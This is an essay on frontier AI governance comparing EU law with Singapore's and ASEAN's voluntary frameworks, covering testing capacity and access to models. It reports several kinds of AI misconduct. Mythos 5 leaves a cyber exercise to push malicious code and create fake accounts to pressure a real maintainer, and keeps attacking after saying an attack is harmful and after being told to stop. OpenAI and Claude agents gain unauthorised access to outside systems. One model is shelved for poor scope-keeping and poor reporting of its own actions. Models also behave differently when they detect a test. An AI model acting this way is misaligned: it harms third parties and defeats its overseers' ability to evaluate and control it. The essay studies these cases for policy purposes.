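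The developer is also the first party that can stop the release, and under the Code it must do so if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can also keep a model off the market as an urgent interim measure, where there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement of the Act. An alarming test result is not in itself an infringement. If the developer documented the result, added strong safeguards and made a reasonable case that the remaining risk was acceptable, it could release the model without anyone's permission.

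No AI law in Singapore would require the developer to tell anyone. A company using AI Verify would record its assessment of cyber misuse in its own files. It could hire an accredited tester or invite the Singapore AI Safety Institute to examine the model, but it could also refuse both. The developer would decide whether to stop. Regulators could discourage banks or hospitals from using the model, but that would do little to keep it away from an attacker.

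In both the EU and Singapore, the developer finds the problem and makes the first judgement about it, so the two systems differ less in the weeks before release than they do afterwards. Once the model is out, an EU regulator has a report, a right to test the model and a way to get it withdrawn, while a Singaporean official has to ask the developer for all of these.

### Is binding law worth its costs?

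Legal scholars were debating soft law for AI well before the EU's rules took effect. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the American law professor Gary Marchant argues for it on the grounds that legislatures are too slow for a technology that changes this fast, whereas the bodies behind guidelines can revise them quickly and apply them across borders. Singapore fits this argument well. IMDA followed its January 2026 framework for AI agents with a testing kit in October, and its crosswalk with NIST lets a company reuse the same documents in two countries. Singapore's approach is also cheaper for a small firm than a legal compliance programme. Marchant concedes that soft law lacks direct enforcement, and suggests that insurers, funders and others could enforce it indirectly. Like pressure from buyers and insurers in Singapore, indirect enforcement is more likely to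 work for faults that hurt the customer than for catastrophic misuse.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, is more pessimistic in *The Tragedy of AI Governance* (2023). He points out that hundreds of guides and principles have not stopped companies from releasing ever more powerful systems. He blames the shift of power from public to private hands, states' fear of driving innovation elsewhere, and weak global institutions. The fear of driving innovation elsewhere is close to Singapore's predicament, which suggests that a country may choose soft law because it has little leverage, even where binding rules would be better.

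Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius show in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that a statute doesn't guarantee accountability either. They criticised the draft for letting most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance and for giving affected people no way to complain to a regulator. The final Act added a right to complain, and the Commission has opened a complaint tool for anyone who suspects a breach within the AI Office's remit. A complaint may lead to an investigation but doesn't bring compensation, which victims in both the EU and Singapore mostly have to seek under other law.

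Critics of the EU model have three further objections, and the first is delay. The EU postponed its main high-risk rules by 16 months, partly so that the necessary standards would be ready, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. MDDI similarly cites immature testing standards as its reason for not legislating. The EU's experience supports that argument for applications, but less strongly for frontier models, because the EU wrote general duties into the Act, left the technical detail to a Code and began enforcing on schedule. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the postponement does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

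The second objection is that the EU relies on companies' own evaluations. The open letter that Uuk describes complains that the most demanding duties rest on "providers' self-declarations", and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office now has the legal power to demand deep access and run its own tests, but it is short of staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 joined that unit, it would have 74 people, while the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 in the AI safety unit. The objection is therefore a good one for now, but it supports hiring more regulators rather than dropping the law.

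The third objection is that computing thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. If a developer could reach the same capability with a tenth of the computing power, a model that once needed 2 × 10^25 operations would need only 2 × 10^24, and the presumption would no longer cover it. The threshold can also cover too many models. The drafting chairs assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 within a few years. A small regulator would then have to oversee many models that are no longer near the frontier.

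The Act addresses both problems. The Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, developers can rebut the presumption, and the Commission must amend the threshold when technology makes this necessary. But amendment only helps if the Commission carries it out, and the Act's text as it stood on 27 July 2026 still had the original threshold of 10^25.

### The ASEAN guides

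Southeast Asia's regional approach looks much more like Singapore's than the EU's. Digital ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in Singapore in February 2024. The guide is voluntary for organisations that design or deploy AI, and it creates no regulator or penalties.

The guide takes much of its structure from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, including the same four areas of practice. It also uses Singapore's method for deciding how involved humans should be, in which a company weighs the probability and severity of harm and then chooses whether a person should make the decision, supervise it or stay out of it. This method is sensible for a loan application but less useful for a general-purpose model, because the developer can't foresee every decision that people will use the model for.

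ASEAN's 2024 guide dealt with traditional AI. An expanded 2025 edition on generative AI adopts the nine dimensions of Singapore's 2024 framework, including those on testing and alignment research. ASEAN governments therefore have a shared vocabulary for frontier risks, but no common threshold for dangerous models, no duty to report incidents and no regional body that could test a model.

A non-binding regional guide suits a group whose members differ greatly in wealth and technical capacity. It leaves each member free to pass its own laws, and some have started to do so.

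### Where Southeast Asian countries diverge

Vietnam has gone furthest in Southeast Asia towards binding AI law. Its National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026, with longer transition periods for systems already in use. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk and puts the heaviest duties on high-risk systems, including an assessment of whether they comply with the rules. It also applies to foreign companies that operate in Vietnam. Singapore has avoided binding law of this kind. However, the Vietnamese law's risk categories depend mainly on what a system does and whom it could harm. The law does not appear to have a counterpart to the EU's regime for systemic-risk models, which has a computing threshold and a regulator entitled to inspect the weights.

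At the end of 2025, the other large economies in the region had plans instead of general AI statutes, and those plans may have moved on since:

- Malaysia issued voluntary guidelines in 2024, and its digital ministry was drafting an AI governance bill that it hoped to bring to Parliament in 2026.
- Thailand consulted in 2025 on draft principles for an AI law, under which sector regulators would decide which uses to prohibit or treat as high-risk.
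- Indonesia had a 2023 circular on AI ethics, which was not binding, and was preparing presidential regulations on a national AI roadmap and on ethics.

All three proposals were mainly concerned with how people use AI. Unlike the EU's chapter, none was built around the capabilities of frontier models.

A government can block an AI product without a general AI law, as Indonesia and Malaysia did in early 2026 when they blocked Grok over its sexualised images. Blocking can work for a chatbot that is already causing visible harm to local users. It would come too late for a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, since an attacker could use the model from another country against targets in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur.

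## Can testing catch catastrophic capabilities, and can Singapore do it?

Testing can find dangerous capabilities. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models worked without human help, and the designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April.

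The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. Testers had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. One Windows security feature was off, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. The test therefore doesn't show whether these models could break into a Singaporean hospital. Still, the models did original security research of a kind AISI had not seen on its earlier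 networks, which is a good reason for hospitals to review their defences.

A second set of tests had more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model attacked real software and hardware and succeeded on 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". These results don't conflict with AISI's because the targets differed, but a minister who saw only one set could easily end up too alarmed or too relaxed.

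Companies sometimes act on bad test results without an order from a regulator. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the following month. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Supporters of voluntary testing can cite this case, since OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own tests. But OpenAI chose the bar itself. It had also signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it is hard to know how much the law influenced the decision.

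### What a clean result leaves open

Testers know a model can break into a network once it has done so, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the capability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or unhelpful instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence that it is weaker than its successors, but they don't prove that nobody could get it through the same network.

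Tools alone can make a model much more capable. Booz Allen, a US contractor, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Then a cheap harness, meaning software that gives a model tools and organises its steps, closed the gap (Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). Booz Allen has a commercial interest in cyber threats, so its ranking deserves some caution. Even so, a regulator who cleared the other 17 models after the first round would have relied on a result that a harness could overturn. Further training can have the same effect, and anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain a model whose weights are public. A test result therefore becomes less reliable as people add tools to the model or retrain it.

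Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use. Testers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

AISI ran into a version of this problem while investigating an incident in its own laboratory. AISI (2026) reports that in July 2026 it was comparing two simulated networks by running seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. In the worst run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the exercise and attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

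In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run with simulated tools to find out why it happened. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar but smaller gap between their answers and actions.

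The gap between what a model says and what it does matters for Singapore because many of its tests, including the benchmarks in Project Moonshot, are sets of questions. A model could answer questions about harm very well and still cause harm during a long task. Singapore's newer kit for AI agents is better at catching this because testers look at what the agent does.

Good behaviour in a simulation is also becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing it. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model says it knows the setting is artificial.

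### What 1,000 clean trials prove

Some of the uncertainty is statistical. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent and representative of real use, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

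After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's network, they would cost about $504 million.

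Tests of long, difficult tasks tend to have far fewer than 1,000 trials. AISI's 122 runs in July come to about 17 for each of the seven models. A model with 17 clean runs could still have a failure rate of up to about 16%. After Mythos 5 had been told to stop, there were 3 attacks in 25 samples, a rate of 12%. At that rate, a tester who ran only five samples would have had a slightly better than even chance of seeing no attack.

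The situation is usually worse than the formula suggests, because real trials rarely meet its assumptions. A thousand rewordings of one question are not independent trials, so testers may learn little more from them than from a handful of different questions. Tests may also not represent real use. For example, testers might give the model short tasks in English, while customers give it long tasks in Malay and connect it to their email. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the assumption that tests represent real use fails completely.

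Adversaries are a further problem because they look for inputs that make a model fail and can reuse the ones they find. Even an attacker who tried inputs at random would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts if the failure rate were 0.3%. The average failure rate is a sensible measure for a bank's chatbot that occasionally quotes the wrong fee, but a single failure might be enough if the model could help someone build a weapon.

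### Harm during development

Even a perfect test before release would miss harm that happens before then, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, monitoring and other controls, and held back certain larger runs for longer.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July. It found the fourth, from January, only after discovering in August that its first search had missed some records.

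Dangerous-capability evaluations can be dangerous, even when a leading developer or a specialist government institute runs them. Any country running them needs access to the models, secure and isolated systems, and people to monitor the tests. AISI has expanded its security and monitoring since July. Singapore would have to make a similar investment before running the most hazardous tests itself.

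### What Singapore AISI tests

The Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) is a partnership between IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. IMDA handles policy and international relations, and both work on the technical side. According to its *About Us* page, Singapore AISI's mandate is to drive the country's AI evaluation and testing work and help fill gaps in the science of AI safety. This mandate is about research and tools, and the institute lists no power to demand a model or stop a release.

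Its technical work mainly covers testing across languages and cultures and testing AI agents. It worked with Japan's institute on translating safety benchmarks, and with Canada's to study whether AI models that grade other models' answers are consistent across languages. It also belongs to an international network of government institutes that test AI together. In the network's 2025 joint exercise on agents, Singapore led the work on data leakage and fraud, while the UK led on cybersecurity.

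Singapore and South Korea later tested whether agents could complete 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks without leaking data. Agents sometimes completed the task correctly but mishandled the data, so Singapore AISI concluded that getting the task right is not enough to show that an agent is safe. In a 2026 red teaming challenge, participants from 14 countries tested applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. Singapore AISI reports that the applications' security was inconsistent and that their protections in languages other than English were inadequate.

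This is useful work that larger institutes might neglect. It also has some bearing on catastrophic risk, because if a safeguard works in English but fails in Malay or Tamil, a malicious user could gain access to a capability that the developer meant to block. Still, Singapore AISI's published projects mostly test for weaknesses in safeguards, not for dangerous capabilities.

The UK has much more capacity than Singapore to test for dangerous capabilities. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed AI body. The division of labour in the 2025 exercise therefore made sense, but it leaves Singapore dependent on its partners for evidence about the most serious cyber risks.

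### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has had more influence on the research agenda. In 2025 it hosted a meeting of AI researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, which produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The document divides safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and control, which means monitoring systems and intervening after deployment. Its priorities include better ways to measure dangerous capabilities and the risk of losing control of AI, and ways for people to keep overseeing and correcting powerful systems.

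The 2026 edition reflects a year of growing misuse and incidents. It looks closely at autonomous agents, and a companion report covers how to manage their risks during development and deployment. Singapore was therefore helping to set research priorities on loss of control while AI Verify's checklist still did not name that risk.

Neither edition imposes duties, so a developer can agree that loss of control needs more research and still decline to let anyone test its model. But they are evidence of what researchers regard as unsolved, and they support MDDI's view that the science of testing is immature.

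### No access to Mythos

Singapore's most obvious limitation in 2026 was its lack of access. Anthropic had given only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. On 5 May, MDDI (2026) told Parliament that the government could not test the model because it did not have access, and that it knew of no local bank with access either. The government was relying on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with AI companies, and was working with partners who had access.

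This approach is reasonable for defence. A hospital doesn't need to run Mythos to know that it should install security updates faster, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore was already writing to the owners of critical infrastructure about AI-enabled threats. But Singapore has to rely on the tests other people choose and when they run them. MDDI had to judge Mythos second-hand, and it called the advance part of a continuum rather than a step change, because OpenAI's widely available GPT-5.5 had comparable cyber skills. The UK's AISI groups the two models together too, but describes both as recent "jumps". The difference in emphasis may be small, but Singapore could not run its own tests on Mythos to check which description fits better.

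IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding on 12 June to develop ways to test models, share information and explore how to gain access to frontier models for safety testing (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). TechNode Global reports that Singapore AISI and other government agencies will help explore a framework for trusted access. Microsoft has its own models and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud service. But selling a released model doesn't necessarily give Microsoft the right to share an unreleased one, so the memorandum is better described as a plan to seek access.

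The same day, Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to its most advanced models in response to a US government directive. The Straits Times opinion piece *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?* (2026) took this as a warning about relying on a few foreign suppliers. Two weeks later, the US allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions (The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026)). According to Lawfare, access to both affected models, Mythos and Fable, was restored on 1 July.

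The MP Kenneth Tiong asked how Singapore would secure access to frontier models against further restrictions, and how far behind the frontier it would be acceptable to fall. On 7 July MDDI (2026) replied that frontier models help with advanced research and cybersecurity but account for a small share of AI demand. It expected export controls and geopolitics to continue to shape access, and planned to work with several providers. It did not say how long a lag would be acceptable. The answer is fairly convincing for businesses, since most can manage with a slightly older model, but less so for safety testing, because the newest model is often the one that most needs examining.

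On 14 October, Anthropic opened an office in Singapore and signed a further agreement, a memorandum with MDDI. The memorandum covers technical exchanges on testing standards and incident response, according to Telecompaper's *Anthropic opens Singapore office and agrees AI cooperation with govt*. That week Anthropic also helped Singapore AISI train experts from government and civil society to evaluate models. But Michael Sellitto, the company's head of Asia-Pacific policy, said that the memorandum gives Singapore no priority access before commercial release (Young and Yeo (2026), in *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*). Singapore did not get this access even though its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is one of Anthropic's major investors and led a US$30 billion funding round in February (Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models*).

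### Could a Singaporean law have secured access?

A Singaporean law probably would not have secured access to Mythos Preview in May. The most natural law would require a developer to let Singapore AISI test a model before selling it in Singapore. Anthropic wasn't selling Mythos Preview to the public anywhere, so that law would not have applied. Parliament could have claimed a right to test any model in the world, but Anthropic had no office in Singapore at the time and would have had little reason to comply.

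American export controls are an even bigger obstacle. If US law forbids a company to give foreigners a model and Singaporean law requires it to do so, the company will almost certainly obey the US, where it has its headquarters, most of its staff and much of its computing power. The EU AI Office's power to demand access could conflict with US law in the same way, although the EU has a larger market to bargain with.

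The UK's experience suggests that expertise may matter more than a statute in getting access to models. For the incident study, AISI's researchers could read the full written reasoning of every model they analysed, and they ran the models with cyber safeguards switched off. AISI and Anthropic also agreed terms for analysing unredacted transcripts. Companies have a reason to grant such access to an institute that can find problems they missed. A small team with a strong record in, for example, multilingual safeguards might also win some access, though the company could still withdraw it.

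A law would be more useful for models that companies already sell in Singapore. It could require the companies to hand over their own evaluation results, or to give Singapore AISI a version with fewer safeguards to test. Anthropic's new office and its plan to host frontier models in Singapore would make such a law somewhat easier to enforce, but the company could close the office or drop the plan if it thought the demands excessive.

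Singapore needs no law or agreement to test open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In the UK AISI's 2025 evaluations, these models trailed the frontier in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months. AISI has since measured narrower gaps, but it warns that open models may not match the latest advances as quickly. Because of this lag, tests of open models would come too late to inform decisions about releasing frontier models. But Singapore would learn what attackers can run without a developer's safeguards, and the experience could help its testers negotiate access to closed models.
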